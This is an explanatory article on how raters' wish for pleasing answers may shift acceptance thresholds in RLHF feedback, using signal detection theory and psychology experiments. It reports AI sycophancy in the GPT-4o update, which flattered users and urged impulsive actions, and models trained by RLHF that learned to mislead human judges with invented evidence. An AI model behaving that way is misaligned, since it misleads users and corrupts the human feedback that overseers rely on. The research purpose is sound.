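# How wanting a pleasing answer shifts raters' acceptance thresholds in human feedback on AI

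## What does signal detection theory say about a person who accepts or rejects AI answers?

Signal detection theory is a mathematical account of how people make yes-or-no decisions on uncertain evidence. Statisticians and psychologists developed it in the early 1950s, and researchers have since applied it to memory tests, mammograms and airport baggage screening. Companies that build AI assistants train them using people's ratings of their answers. Like a baggage screener, a rater has to say yes or no without being sure. She may wrongly accept an answer because she cannot tell it from a correct one, or because she can tell them apart to some extent but asks for too little evidence before she says yes.

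A user with a cold tells an assistant that antibiotics will clear it up and asks how many days that will take. The assistant agrees and says three days. The answer is wrong, because viruses cause colds and antibiotics act on bacteria, but it sounds competent and is what the user hoped to hear. A rater then has to accept or reject it. If the rater is the user herself, she would like the answer to be true. A paid rater has less reason to care, though she may still like an answer that is friendly to the person who asked. For both raters, this is a pleasing answer, meaning one that the rater would like to be true or good.

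### From a rating to a trained assistant

Reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF, is the training method that made such ratings important. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, divides it into three steps. Developers begin with a language model that can already follow instructions. They then collect records of which of two or more AI answers a person chose, called preference data, and use them to train a second model, the reward model, to score the chosen answers above the others. In the last step, the assistant writes many answers, the reward model scores them in place of human raters, and an algorithm adjusts the assistant to make high-scoring answers more likely. If raters lean towards pleasing answers, the reward model can learn the same preference and pass it to the assistant.

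Some applications ask for a thumbs-up or thumbs-down on a single answer, which is the accept-or-reject decision described above. More commonly, Lambert reports, raters see two answers and mark which is better and by how much. This comparison has no threshold for saying yes, so a liking for pleasing answers affects it differently. Lambert also points out that the chosen answer need not be correct, only better than the other one. RLHF is now one part of a longer training process. For mathematics and other work that a computer can check, developers also reward the model directly for answers that pass, so human ratings matter most where no such check exists.

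A leaning towards pleasing answers would produce sycophancy, in which the assistant agrees with or validates a user when the facts or sound judgment call for correction. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) defines sycophancy more narrowly, as favouring responses that affirm the user's beliefs over more truthful ones. *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (2026) describes work that uses a broader definition, which also includes protecting the user's self-image and taking the user's side in a moral conflict, whichever side that is.

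The best-known case began on 25 April 2025, when OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged impulsive actions. OpenAI began withdrawing the update three days later. Among other changes, the update had added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks, and OpenAI wrote that such feedback "can sometimes favor more agreeable responses". It believed that the changes together had weakened the main reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check. Because OpenAI made several changes at once, it is unclear from this episode how much the feedback signal contributed to the sycophancy.

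It matters who rates the answers, because a real user is more likely than a paid rater to have a personal stake in what an answer says. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026) examines both kinds of rater, among other collections. In HH-RLHF, paid crowdworkers play the part of a user, while in Chatbot Arena, a public website, real users vote on answers to their own questions. Lambert credits the researcher John Schulman with raising the open question of whether the person who writes a prompt should also rate the responses, given the risk of sycophancy. Splitting the two jobs is difficult in a conversation of several turns, which cannot easily wait for somebody else's rating before it goes on.

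### Two numbers for one rater

Signal detection theory assumes that the rater combines everything she notices about an answer into a single quantity, the strength of her evidence that it is correct. For the antibiotics answer, she might consider the confident tone, what she remembers from school and whether the three days match her experience. Correct answers give stronger evidence on average, but some wrong answers look good and some correct ones look doubtful. When plotted, the strength of evidence forms two overlapping bell curves, one for correct answers and one for wrong answers. In the simplest version of the theory, the curves have the same width.

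The rater picks a point on this scale and accepts whatever lies above it. That point is her criterion, or acceptance threshold. Accepting a correct answer is a hit. Accepting an incorrect one is a false acceptance, which psychologists usually call a false alarm. Write H for the share of correct answers she accepts and F for the share of wrong answers she accepts. Wixted (2026), in *Signal Detection Theory*, an encyclopedia article, gives the two standard measures:

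d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −[z(H) + z(F)] / 2

The function z converts a proportion into a position on the standard bell curve, measured in standard deviations, so 50% becomes 0 and 84% becomes about 1. The first measure, d′ (pronounced "d-prime"), is the distance between the centres of the two bell curves and represents the rater's sensitivity. The second, c, is the position of her criterion relative to the midpoint between those centres. She is neutral when c is 0, lenient when it is negative and strict when it is positive.

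Suppose a rater with d′ = 1 judges 100 correct and 100 wrong answers. With a neutral criterion, she accepts 69 correct answers and 31 wrong ones. If she relaxes the criterion to −0.5, she accepts 84 correct answers and 50 wrong ones. The table includes two other raters for comparison.

| Rater | d′ | c | Correct answers accepted, of 100 | Wrong answers accepted, of 100 | Judgments that are right |
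|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 1 | 0 | 69 | 31 | 69% |
| Lenient | 1 | −0.5 | 84 | 50 | 67% |
| Strict | 1 | +0.5 | 50 | 16 | 67% |
| Neutral, slightly less able | 0.88 | 0 | 67 | 33 | 67% |

The lenient rater is as good as the neutral one at telling right answers from wrong. Her total accuracy is only two points lower, because the additional correct answers she accepts nearly make up for the additional wrong ones. But she accepts over 50% more wrong answers than the neutral rater does. A company that tracked only accuracy would see almost no difference between the two. It also couldn't distinguish her from the strict rater, who accepts less than a third as many wrong answers as she does, or from the rater who is a little worse at the task. A more lenient criterion lowers accuracy further. Wixted compares two people with the same sensitivity, d′ = 2, one neutral and the other at c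 = −1, who score 84% and 74%. A researcher who went by the scores would wrongly conclude that the second person had the worse memory.

The false-acceptance rate alone is also not enough to distinguish a lenient rater from one who is guessing. The lenient rater in the table and a rater who flips a coin both accept half of all wrong answers, but the lenient rater accepts 84 of 100 correct answers and the coin-flipper accepts 50. Any test of raters therefore has to include both correct and wrong answers.

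Plotting the hit rate against the false-acceptance rate for every possible criterion gives a curve called the receiver operating characteristic, or ROC. The curve for d′ = 1 passes through the first three rows of the table. A rater who only becomes more lenient moves up the same curve, while one who gets better at the task moves to a higher curve. Researchers can find several points on a rater's curve in one session by asking how confident the rater is, instead of just yes or no, and treating each confidence level as a possible threshold. Landy explains in the handbook chapter *Signal Detection Theory* that the same plot can be used to check the assumption of equal widths. If that assumption fails, the curve is lopsided, and a c calculated from one pair of rates is less trustworthy.

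### Two studies of accepting and rejecting AI output

Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Accuracy*, applied these measures to AI output, using AI models rather than people as judges. Five models reviewed restaurant recommendations that either met all of a customer's requirements or broke one. The models could always see the customer review that exposed the fault. The researchers varied how much detail, if any, each recommendation gave about how it had been checked. The models caught between 99.3% and 100% of the errors at every level of detail, so the common worry that a long account leads reviewers to approve bad work did not hold for them. The level of detail did affect how they judged correct recommendations. The most susceptible model wrongly rejected 58% of these with no account and 96% with the most detailed one.

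Chen and colleagues interpret this as a shift in criterion towards rejection, with no loss in the ability to detect errors. The shift is hard to dispute, but the claim about ability is less secure as a claim about d′, because nearly every error was caught, which left no room for a higher detection rate to show. The result also doesn't show which way people's criterion would move.

In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024), Wen, Zhong and colleagues hired 35 experienced readers and ten students to judge output from the same model before and after RLHF. The readers had three minutes to decide whether the model had answered a question about a long passage correctly, and the students had ten minutes to decide whether a computer program worked. The training barely improved the share of correct answers, but people approved more answers after it. Among questions that both versions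 got wrong, false acceptances on the reading task rose from 41.0% to 65.1% with a reward model built for that task, and from 46.7% to 70.2% with one built from Chatbot Arena votes. On the programming task, they rose from 29.6% to 47.9%.

These were small models by today's standards. The readers earned $3 for a right judgment and $1.50 for a wrong one, whether they accepted or rejected the answer, so their pay gave them no reason to lean towards acceptance. Nothing suggests that they wanted the wrong answers to be true, either. Wen and colleagues found that the answers had changed. After training, the model argued more consistently for its wrong answers and invented more convincing evidence. In signal detection terms, the bell curve for wrong answers moved towards the curve for correct ones, which is a loss of sensitivity.

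Even so, c would probably have moved too. If the readers kept accepting the same share of correct answers, a rise in false acceptances from 41.0% to 65.1% would lower d′ by about 0.6 and c by about 0.3. This can happen without the readers becoming less demanding, because c is measured from the midpoint between the two bell curves, and that midpoint has moved. A more negative c for pleasing answers therefore does not by itself prove that raters have relaxed their standards.

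### When it pays to be lenient

Leniency can be the right policy. The best criterion depends on how common correct answers are and on what each kind of mistake costs. Locke and Robinson (2021), in *Affective Bias Through the Lens of Signal Detection Theory*, give a formula for the criterion that earns the most over many decisions. For a rater of AI answers it reads:

best c = ln β / d′

β = [P(wrong) / P(correct)] × [V(reject, wrong) − V(accept, wrong)] / [V(accept, correct) − V(reject, correct)]

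P is the proportion of answers of each kind, V is the value to the rater of accepting or rejecting an answer of a given kind, and ln is the natural logarithm. The top of the right-hand fraction is what the rater gains by rejecting a wrong answer instead of accepting it, and the bottom is what she gains by accepting a correct answer instead of rejecting it. When correct and wrong answers are equally common and the two gains are equal, β is 1 and its logarithm is 0, so the neutral criterion is best. If the answers are still equally common but rejecting a correct one loses the rater more value than accepting a wrong one, β drops below 1 and the best criterion is negative.

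The lenient rater in the table could therefore be behaving sensibly. With d′ = 1, a criterion of −0.5 is optimal if half the answers are correct and rejecting a correct answer is about 1.65 times as bad as accepting a wrong one. It is also optimal if the two mistakes are equally bad and 62% of the answers are correct.

Larger imbalances in payoffs can move the best criterion a long way. In an exercise on the teaching site decidables' *Bias and Incentive*, a player gains $90 for a hit and loses $90 for a miss, but when there is nothing to detect, she gains only $10 for saying no and loses only $10 for saying yes. The best β is then one ninth. If her d′ is 1, her best criterion is about c = −2.2, and she says yes to nearly everything, including about 96 of every 100 cases where the right response is no. If her d′ were 2, the best criterion would be about −1.1 and she would say yes to about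 54 of every 100 such cases, because a player who can tell the cases apart more easily has less need to lean toward one answer.

The proportion of correct answers matters a good deal for AI feedback, because assistants are now right on most ordinary questions. Suppose that 80% of the answers are correct and a rater with d′ = 1 wants only to be right as often as possible. Her best criterion is about −1.4. She will judge 81% of the answers correctly, compared with 69% under a neutral criterion of zero, but she will also accept 81 of every 100 wrong answers. She is doing a good job by her own standard, but a developer who needs her to catch wrong answers would disagree, because they place different weights on the two kinds of error. If accepting a wrong answer were four times as bad as rejecting a right one, her best criterion would be zero.

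Lynn and Barrett (2014), in *"Utilizing" Signal Detection Theory*, show the same conflict between accuracy and usefulness. In one of their simulations, a false alarm lost 15 points and a miss lost 1. A neutral criterion was the most accurate, with 84% of judgments right. A stricter criterion got 82% right but earned more points on average (7.5 against 7.1). So whether a rater's threshold is misplaced depends on what the ratings are for.

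### Being paid to say yes and wishing it were true

A reward for accepting answers also lowers the best criterion. Suppose a rater with d′ = 1 earns one point for every right judgment and nothing for a wrong one, and correct and wrong answers are equally common. Her best criterion is 0. Now suppose she also earns a quarter of a point each time she accepts, whether or not the answer is correct. Rejecting a wrong answer then earns her only 0.75 points more than accepting it, while accepting a correct one earns her 1.25 points more than rejecting it. The formula gives β = 0.6 and a best criterion of about −0.5, so she earns the most points on average by accepting more often than she did without the bonus.

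Suppose instead that she gets no bonus, but has a cold and would be delighted if antibiotics cured it. If the answer is correct, she gets that benefit whether she clicked "accept" or "reject". Her delight adds the same amount to V(accept, correct) and V(reject, correct), so it cancels when one is subtracted from the other. β stays at 1, and her wish, however strong, gives her no reason to lower her threshold.

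People may still lower their criterion for accepting an answer, and the formula helps identify where they could go wrong. A hopeful rater might overestimate how often answers like this one are correct. She might also enjoy agreeing, or feel relieved to have the matter settled, and either feeling would be a small reward for saying yes. Such rewards matter most when little else is at stake. A user who clicks a thumbs-up under an answer gets nothing for being right, so a slight pleasure in approving may be enough to decide the matter. The answer might also look better supported to a hopeful rater. *Dynamic Integration of Reward and Stimulus Information in Perceptual Decision-Making* notes, in an analysis of monkeys choosing for rewards, that a shift in the evidence one way has the same effect on choices as a shift in the criterion the other way.

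Experiments often mix the effects of payment with those of wanting a particular answer. Locke and Robinson reanalysed one in which people had to say whether a tone was high or low, and a correct "high" earned four times as much as a correct "low". With these payoffs and participants' d′ of about 3.5, the best criterion was −0.4, a clear lean towards "high". Healthy participants averaged −0.13, while those with symptoms of anxiety or low mood averaged 0.05, which is no lean towards "high". The healthy group's result fits Landy's report that people usually move their criterion in the direction the payoffs favour, but not far enough.

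A participant in that experiment had two reasons to lean towards answering "high". The pay made that answer sensible, and she presumably hoped for a high tone because only a high tone could bring the large reward. Her criterion alone cannot show how much each reason contributed. To isolate the effect of hope, an experimenter has to base the prize on which tone is played, regardless of the participant's answer, and reward correct answers separately.

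## Does wanting an outcome lower the threshold or weaken the ability to discriminate?

Psychologists have mostly used pictures to study how wishes affect judgment, because an experimenter can control what a picture contains and attach a prize to it. The participants in the experiments below were students and other volunteers, and none of them judged AI answers.

Balcetis and Dunning (2006), in *See What You Want to See*, told 88 Cornell undergraduates that a computer was about to choose their drink. For some, a letter on the screen meant fresh orange juice and a number meant a foul-smelling green smoothie. For the others it was the reverse. The screen then flashed a figure that looks like both a B and a 13. Among students hoping for a letter, 72% reported a B and nobody reported a 13. Among those hoping for a number, 61% reported a 13 and 24% a B. The rest said they had seen nothing. These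 percentages leave out 25 students, 15 of whom had noticed that the figure was ambiguous.

To check whether the students had lied to avoid the smoothie, Balcetis and Dunning put the same drinks at stake for 28 others but showed them an unmistakable B or 13. All 28 reported it correctly. In another experiment, with a drawing that looks like both a horse and a seal, 67% of those hoping for a horse saw one, compared with 27% of those hoping for a seal. This difference disappeared when nothing depended on which animal they saw.

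Wishes clearly affected the reports, but the experiments cannot show whether they changed the criterion or sensitivity. An ambiguous figure has no correct answer, so there are no hits or false acceptances from which to calculate d′ or c. The unmistakable figures had correct answers, but nobody made a mistake on them, so those responses cannot settle the question either.

### A prize that does not depend on the answer

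*Neurocomputational mechanisms underlying motivated seeing* (Leong, Hughes and colleagues, 2019) reports an experiment in which thirty people in a brain scanner looked at blends of a face and an indoor or outdoor scene. They earned 10 cents each time they correctly said which of the two was stronger. Before each picture, a supposed teammate bet on what it would mostly show. The participant won 40 cents if the bet was right and lost 40 cents if it was wrong, whatever the participant answered. Participants knew that the teammate had not seen the picture, and the bets were right exactly half the time.

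Suppose the teammate has bet on a face. If the picture is mostly face, the participant gets 50 cents for saying "face" and 40 cents for saying "scene". If it is mostly scene, she loses 30 cents for saying "scene" and 40 cents for saying "face". The right answer is worth 10 cents more in both cases, so β is 1 and a neutral criterion pays best. She does better financially when the picture is mostly face, but she can't earn more by favoring "face" in her answers.

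Participants leaned towards the hoped-for answer anyway, saying "scene" more often when the teammate had bet on a scene than when the teammate had bet on a face. The difference was 0.33 in log-odds, the logarithm of the odds of answering "scene" rather than "face". For a picture that participants would otherwise call a scene half the time, that means about 54% "scene" answers when the teammate had bet on a scene and 46% when the teammate had bet on a face.

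Reading the word "scene" before the picture might alone have this effect, so on half of the trials an opponent placed the bet, and participants won money when the opponent was wrong. On those trials, participants leaned away from the category the opponent had named, by 0.47 in log-odds, which is hard to explain by the word alone. A second group of 28 people, tested outside the scanner, showed the same pattern.

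These effects are small. The criterion differed by roughly 0.2 to 0.3 units of c between hoping for a scene and hoping for a face, so each hope shifted it only about 0.10 to 0.15 from the midpoint. More biased participants earned less, but the line fitted to their earnings implies that an average bias cost about 25 cents out of roughly $11.

Leong and colleagues also checked whether low sensitivity could explain the result. People who are bad at telling faces from scenes might rely on the bet instead, in which case the most biased participants should also have responded least to what was in the picture. But the estimated relationship between bias and responsiveness to the picture was −0.02 (95% confidence interval −0.08 to 0.03). This is fair evidence that biased people were not generally worse at the task. It does not show whether a person becomes worse at it when she starts to hope for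 an outcome, which is the more important question here. The main task had no trials without a bet, so there was no neutral condition for comparison.

### A head start or a steady push

Signal detection theory treats a decision as a single reading of the evidence. The drift diffusion model adds time, so researchers can use the speed of an answer as well as the answer itself. In this model, noisy evidence accumulates from a starting point until it reaches one of two boundaries, here "face" and "scene", and the person gives the matching answer. The drift rate is the average speed and direction of the accumulation. An obvious scene produces a fast drift towards the "scene" boundary. An even blend of the two produces almost no drift, so noise determines which boundary the evidence reaches first.

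A wish can affect this process in two ways. It can move the starting point closer to the hoped-for boundary, so that less evidence is enough to reach it. It can also add a constant push to the drift, so that every picture seems to offer a little more evidence for the hoped-for answer. With the noise set to 1, the chance of answering "scene" is:

P(scene) = (1 − e^(−2vza)) / (1 − e^(−2va))

Here v is the drift rate, a is the distance between the boundaries, and z is the starting point as a fraction of that distance. When v is zero, the chance equals z.

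Both biases make "scene" answers more common for both scenes and faces, so in signal detection theory both would appear as a shift in the criterion, c. A loss of sensitivity would instead make the drift depend less on what the picture shows.

A biased starting point and a biased drift can produce the same proportion of answers, so the two can't be distinguished from the answers alone. In simulations by Leong and colleagues, the boundaries were 2.4 apart and the picture favoured neither answer. Starting 67% of the way to the "scene" boundary produced about 67% "scene" answers, and so did starting halfway with a drift of 0.30. But the response times differed. A biased starting point mostly affects fast answers, because in slow ones the noise has had time to outweigh it, whereas a biased drift affects fast and slow answers alike.

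Leong and colleagues fitted the model to their participants' answers and response times, and the version that fit best included both biases. The estimated starting-point bias was 0.051, which moves the starting point from 50% to 51.3% of the way to the hoped-for boundary. The estimated drift bias was 0.092. For an evenly blended picture, the formula gives 51% hoped-for answers with the starting-point bias alone, 55% with the drift bias alone and 57% with both. The drift bias therefore accounted for most of the shift toward hoped-for answers in this experiment.

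Leong and colleagues interpret the head start (the starting-point bias) as a response bias, a change in what people report, and the push (the drift bias) as a perceptual bias, a change in what they see. However, a readiness to respond that grows while the person is deciding could also change the drift. Their brain scans gave this interpretation some support. Activity in the nucleus accumbens, a region involved in anticipating rewards, was higher before participants gave the hoped-for answer, and the difference began before the picture appeared. People in whom this region responded more strongly also had a larger starting-point bias. When participants wanted to see a scene, activity in visual areas resembled the response to a scene slightly more. This effect was associated with the drift bias and was clear only in the more biased half of the participants. Sharot, in *Is visual representation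 coloured by desire?*, points out that the researchers did not record eye movements, so they cannot rule out that hopeful participants attended to different parts of the picture.

### Arousal and the pull of a $3 bonus

A second experiment had the neutral condition that the first one lacked. Leong, Dziembaj and D’Esposito (2021), in *Pupil-Linked Arousal Biases Evidence Accumulation Toward Desirable Percepts During Perceptual Decision-Making*, showed 38 people blends of faces and scenes in blocks of 25 pictures. Each right answer earned 5 cents. Participants also received a $3 bonus in some blocks if most of the pictures were faces, and in others if most were scenes. The remaining blocks had no bonus. The experimenters told participants that the bonus depended on the pictures and not on their answers.

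Compared with neutral blocks, the face bonus moved answers towards "face" by 0.15 in log-odds, and the scene bonus moved them towards "scene" by 0.25. These are shifts in c of roughly 0.09 to 0.16, close to the size in the earlier experiment. The model again fitted best when it included both biases, but their relative sizes had changed. The table gives the estimates with their 95% credible intervals, which have a 95% probability of containing the true value, given the model.

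| | 2019 experiment (30 people) | 2021 experiment (38 people) |
|---|---|---|
| Starting-point bias | 0.051 (−0.003 to 0.105) | 0.100 (0.053 to 0.145) |
| Drift bias | 0.092 (0.015 to 0.168) | 0.048 (0.0004 to 0.094) |
| Second-best model | Drift bias only | Starting-point bias only |

If the boundaries were about as far apart in 2021 as in 2019, the two biases contributed almost equally in the 2021 experiment. In both experiments, people leaned towards what they hoped for, but the estimates of how much each bias contributed were much less consistent. In each experiment, the interval for one of the two biases touches or nearly touches zero.

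The 2021 experiment also measured pupil size, which increases with physiological arousal. Pupils widened more before participants gave the hoped-for answer than before they gave the other one. Wider pupils were associated with a larger drift bias and less accurate answers, but not with a larger starting-point bias. The experiment did not manipulate arousal, so it cannot show that arousal caused the bias. A stronger bias could also explain the lower accuracy, even if participants' ability to discriminate did not weaken.

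By contrast, De Gee, Tsetsos and colleagues (2020), in *Pupil-linked phasic arousal predicts a reduction of choice bias across species*, found that larger pupil responses went with less bias. Leong and colleagues suggest that participants in such studies did not care which answer was correct, so arousal made them more responsive to the whole stimulus. In their own task, participants were already attending to the features they hoped to see, and arousal may have amplified those features. This explanation is plausible, but nobody has tested it by raising arousal in both kinds of task.

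### Money for any right answer

Motivation can also move the criterion when people have no favourite answer. Reckless, Ousdal and colleagues (2014), in *The left inferior frontal gyrus is involved in adjusting response bias*, showed people six line drawings for about a quarter of a second and asked whether one of them was an animal. The stakes appeared on the next screen, after the drawings had gone, so money could not make people look harder. In one session, some trials paid 10 Norwegian kroner (about $1.50) for a right answer, and in the other, some trials took away 10 kroner for a wrong one. Both sessions also had trials with no money at stake. The analysis covered 24 people, after the researchers excluded four who could not do the task.

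| | c | d′ |
|---|---|---|
| Neutral trials, session with gains | 0.25 | 1.20 |
| Chance to win money | 0.08 | 1.09 |
| Neutral trials, session with losses | 0.31 | 1.43 |
| Risk of losing money | 0.13 | 1.19 |

Reckless and colleagues found that the criterion fell by 0.17 when people could win money and by 0.18 when they could lose it. Both shifts were statistically significant. They found no significant effect on d′, which measures the ability to discriminate (p = 0.07).

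A correct "no" earned or saved as much as a correct "yes", and half of the displays contained an animal, so the best criterion was 0 throughout. Participants began on the strict side and moved towards 0, but on average they were still slightly strict when money was at stake. These results show that higher stakes can move the criterion by almost 0.2, in this case towards its best value. They don't show whether people become more lenient when they want the answer to be "yes".

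### How secure is "criterion, not sensitivity"?

The evidence for a shift in the criterion is good. The shift appeared in both experiments on hope and in the second group of the 2019 study, even though it cost participants money. It was modest, about 0.10 to 0.15 from neutral. If hope had the same effect on a rater of AI answers with d′ = 1 and a neutral criterion, a shift of 0.15 would lead her to accept 36 of every 100 bad answers instead of 31, and 74 of every 100 good answers instead of 69. The prizes in these experiments were 40 cents and $3. A user with a stronger wish might shift further, but none of the experiments tested this.

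The evidence that sensitivity stays the same is much weaker. The 2019 check compared more biased people with less biased ones. The 2021 experiment had the neutral blocks needed for a better test, but its main model assumed equal sensitivity by using the same estimate of how strongly the picture affected the drift in neutral and bonus blocks. Sixteen of the 25 pictures in each block were also at the point where people split evenly between "face" and "scene", which made them very good for detecting a bias but nearly useless for measuring how well people discriminate.

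Reckless and colleagues' experiment was too small to distinguish a harmless effect on d′ from a serious one, so its p-value of 0.07 is not evidence of no effect. Average d′ fell in both sessions, and when people risked losing money it fell by 0.24, numerically more than the shift in c. Each condition had only 34 trials, half with an animal and half without, so chance alone gives one person's d′ a standard error of about 0.5. Over 24 people, a rough calculation puts the 95% range for the 0.24 fall anywhere from no change to about 0.5.

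A person with the average criterion and d′ from neutral trials in the session with losses would say "yes" to 15 of every 100 displays without an animal. With the averages under the risk of loss, she would say "yes" to 23. If only her criterion had moved, she would say "yes" to 20. The fall in d′, if real, accounts for almost half of the extra errors. It would also make her less accurate overall (72% instead of 75%), even though her criterion had moved closer to the best position.

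Experiments that pay more for one answer than for the other give better evidence on sensitivity. In one of them, *Reward expectation yields distinct effects on sensory processing and decision making* (2025), switching the larger reward from a correct "no" to a correct "yes" on one side of the screen lowered the criterion, c, there by 0.46. The paper also includes a Bayesian test, which can provide evidence that an effect is absent. The data were about three times as likely if the switch had no effect on sensitivity, d′, as if it had one. This is moderate support for unchanged sensitivity, but the experiment tested the effect of payment, not of hoping for a particular answer.

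A much larger study suggests that d′ may not stay completely fixed even then. Zheng, Xue and colleagues (2026), in *Type-1 and type-2 decisions feature computational noise of similar magnitude*, recruited 319 people online to judge which of two squares held more dots. When one answer paid three times as much as the other, participants moved their criterion too little to maximize their earnings, and their measured d′ fell somewhat. Zheng and colleagues attribute such a drop to noise in the criterion, because people find it harder to hold a shifted threshold steady from one trial to the next. In a simple model of this noise, a threshold that varies with a standard deviation of 0.5 would reduce a true d′ of 1.43 to a measured 1.28, even though the person sees the dots as well as before. A small drop in d′ can therefore be a by-product of moving the criterion.

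Motivation can also raise d′. In *Motivation biases behavior but not perception*, Wolf, Lappe and Riddell (2026) measured a d′ of 0.63 where targets were worth more and 0.45 where they were worth less. The difference was borderline, and they traced it to where people looked. The results so far fit a small, fairly consistent shift in the criterion, along with changes in sensitivity that depend on the task. Most of these studies were too small to measure changes in sensitivity or were not designed to do so.

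People also differ a great deal. In Reckless and colleagues' experiment, the standard deviation of the criterion c between people was 0.29 to 0.41, about twice the average effect of money, although part of that spread is measurement error due to the small number of trials. Most participants in the 2019 experiment leaned towards the picture they hoped for, but some hardly did. People also don't seem to know how far their own threshold has moved. When Reckless and colleagues asked participants whether they had used a different strategy when money was at stake, the answers did not correlate significantly with the actual change in their criterion.

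## Do people with a lowered threshold see differently or only answer differently?

In the experiments on hope, participants said "scene" slightly more often when a scene would win them money. This could have been a response bias, in which the picture looked the same but they were readier to answer "scene", or a perceptual bias, in which the picture looked more like a scene. They may also have looked at different parts of the picture and so taken in more scene than face. Similarly, a rater who accepts pleasing answers too easily could be saying yes on weak evidence, seeing the evidence as stronger than it is, or reading only the encouraging parts. Her measured criterion, c, could be the same in all three cases.

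### Why a shift in c leaves the question open

Researchers have often treated d′ as the measure of perception and c as the measure of decision, and so taken a shift in c alone to mean that people had only changed their answers. Witt, Taylor and colleagues show in *Signal detection measures cannot distinguish perceptual biases from response biases* that this is a mistake. Their example is the Müller-Lyer illusion, which is generally accepted to change how a line looks. The line looks longer when the short tails at its ends flare outwards and shorter when they fold back over it.

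Witt and colleagues simulated ten observers who had to say whether a line was long (7 cm) or short (5 cm). An observer's impression of a line's length varied randomly from trial to trial, with a standard deviation of 1.2 cm. Observers answered "long" whenever the line seemed longer than 6 cm. Tails on the lines created an illusion that changed their apparent length by 13%, but the threshold stayed at 6 cm. The illusion changed c and had no effect on d′. Witt and colleagues then reran the simulation with no illusion and a shifted threshold, and got similar values for both measures.

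If the illusion moves both bell curves up by 0.8 cm and the threshold stays put, the threshold ends up 0.8 cm below their midpoint, and c falls just as if the observer had lowered the threshold. The table shows the expected results for these settings if outward tails make both lines look 0.8 cm longer.

| | Average apparent length, short and long line | Threshold | Long lines called "long" | Short lines called "long" | d′ | c |
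|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No tails | 5 and 7 cm | 6 cm | 80% | 20% | 1.67 | 0 |
| Illusion, same threshold | 5.8 and 7.8 cm | 6 cm | 93% | 43% | 1.67 | −0.67 |
| No illusion, lower threshold | 5 and 7 cm | 5.2 cm | 93% | 43% | 1.67 | −0.67 |

The last two observers give the same answers equally often, so we can't distinguish them by any calculation from hits and false acceptances. Witt and colleagues list several published studies that drew a conclusion anyway. In one, two objects moved towards each other and people said whether they had bounced or passed through. A sound at the moment of contact made people answer "bounced" more often. It changed c but not d′, so the researchers concluded that it affected decisions and not perception. But they would have got the same result if the sound had made the objects appear to bounce.

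Witt and colleagues make an exception for tasks in which half the trials contain nothing to detect. A perceptual bias can then strengthen the signal only on trials that have one, so they expect it to change d′ and not c. But c, as usually calculated, would change too. If a signal becomes easier to see, so that z(H) rises by 0.4 while z(F) stays the same, d′ rises by 0.4 and c falls by 0.2. The exception would also rarely help with AI feedback, because raters have text to judge whether an answer is right or wrong, and a hopeful reader could find either kind of answer more convincing than she should.

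### Asking people to reproduce what they saw

If yes-or-no answers cannot separate the two biases, an experimenter can ask people to reproduce what they saw. Sánchez-Fuenzalida, van Gaal and colleagues (2023) did this online with 138 University of Amsterdam students in *Predictions and rewards affect decision-making but not subjective experience*. The students saw a line for half a second, then either said whether it was longer or shorter than a reference line seen earlier or reproduced its length. They learned which task to do only after the line had gone, so they could not look at it differently for the two tasks.

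The researchers tried to bias three groups of students, each in a different way. One group saw lines with Müller-Lyer arrowheads. The second saw more long lines than short ones, or the reverse. The third lost more points for one kind of mistake than for the other. Each student did one block biased towards "long" and one towards "short". The table shows how far apart the two blocks were, in standard deviations (Cohen's d).

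| Source of bias | Effect on decisions | Effect on reproduced length |
|---|---|---|
| Müller-Lyer illusion | 0.67 | 1.29 |
| One kind of line more common | 0.79 | 0.15 |
| Unequal penalties | 1.08 | −0.12 |

The penalties shifted decisions more than the illusion did, yet students under penalties reproduced almost the same lengths in both blocks. They were not drawing at random, because their reproductions correlated with the real lengths at about 0.71. The data on reproduced length were about four times as likely if the penalties and the frequencies had no effect as if they had one, which is moderate evidence for a pure response bias. The large effect of the illusion shows that the method can detect a perceptual bias.

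However, the penalties gave students a good reason to favor one answer. Before the experiment began, they had to pick, ten times in a row, the answer that would be best under the penalties if they were unsure. The experiment shows that people can change their answers in response to penalties without seeing anything differently. It did not test whether this is also true of someone who hopes for a long line but gains nothing by saying "long".

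Reproductions can also pick up a response bias. Sánchez-Fuenzalida, Jungerius and colleagues (2026), in *The act of detecting a stimulus contaminates measures of conscious experience*, tested 505 people in experiments with a faint striped patch that was sometimes absent. In the first experiment, participants said on some trials whether the patch had been there, and on others adjusted a second patch until it matched what they had seen. When misses lost five times as many points as false alarms, participants set a higher contrast on average, even on trials with no patch (d = 0.58). This does not necessarily mean that the penalty made them see patches that were not there.

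But that average depends on how often people set the contrast to zero, meaning "nothing there", and on how strong a patch they set otherwise. Modelling showed that the penalties, and a higher proportion of trials with a patch, affected the average by changing how often people set zero. A small cue that drew attention to the patch's location did change the contrast people set when they had seen something. When the researchers removed the yes-or-no task in a later experiment, the response bias disappeared from the reproductions, so having to give verdicts on some trials had affected how people described their experience on others. Something similar could happen to a rater who has to accept or reject answers and also score how well supported they look, though nobody in these experiments rated text.

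Asking people how sure they are doesn't help much either. *Confidence reports during perceptual decision making dissociate from changes in subjective experience* (Sánchez-Fuenzalida, van Gaal and colleagues, 2025) describes two experiments with 204 people that added confidence ratings to the same line task. Unequal penalties and unequal frequencies shifted confidence too, although the penalties contained no information about which answer was correct. A rater who feels sure about a pleasing answer may therefore still have only a response bias.

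### Why response times do not settle it either

The drift diffusion model seemed to offer a way to distinguish response bias from perceptual bias. Leong and colleagues interpreted a starting point closer to one answer as response bias, and a shift in the drift toward that answer as perceptual bias. Sánchez-Fuenzalida and colleagues tested this interpretation in 2023 with another 220 students and the same three sources of bias. Some of the results agreed with it. Penalties and frequencies affected fast answers more than slow ones, while the illusion affected both about equally.

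However, the penalties and frequencies also changed the drift, and in one of the three experiments the penalties changed it more than the illusion did. The researchers could see a difference between the biases only because they measured all of them in the same task. They could not have told which kind a bias was from its estimates alone.

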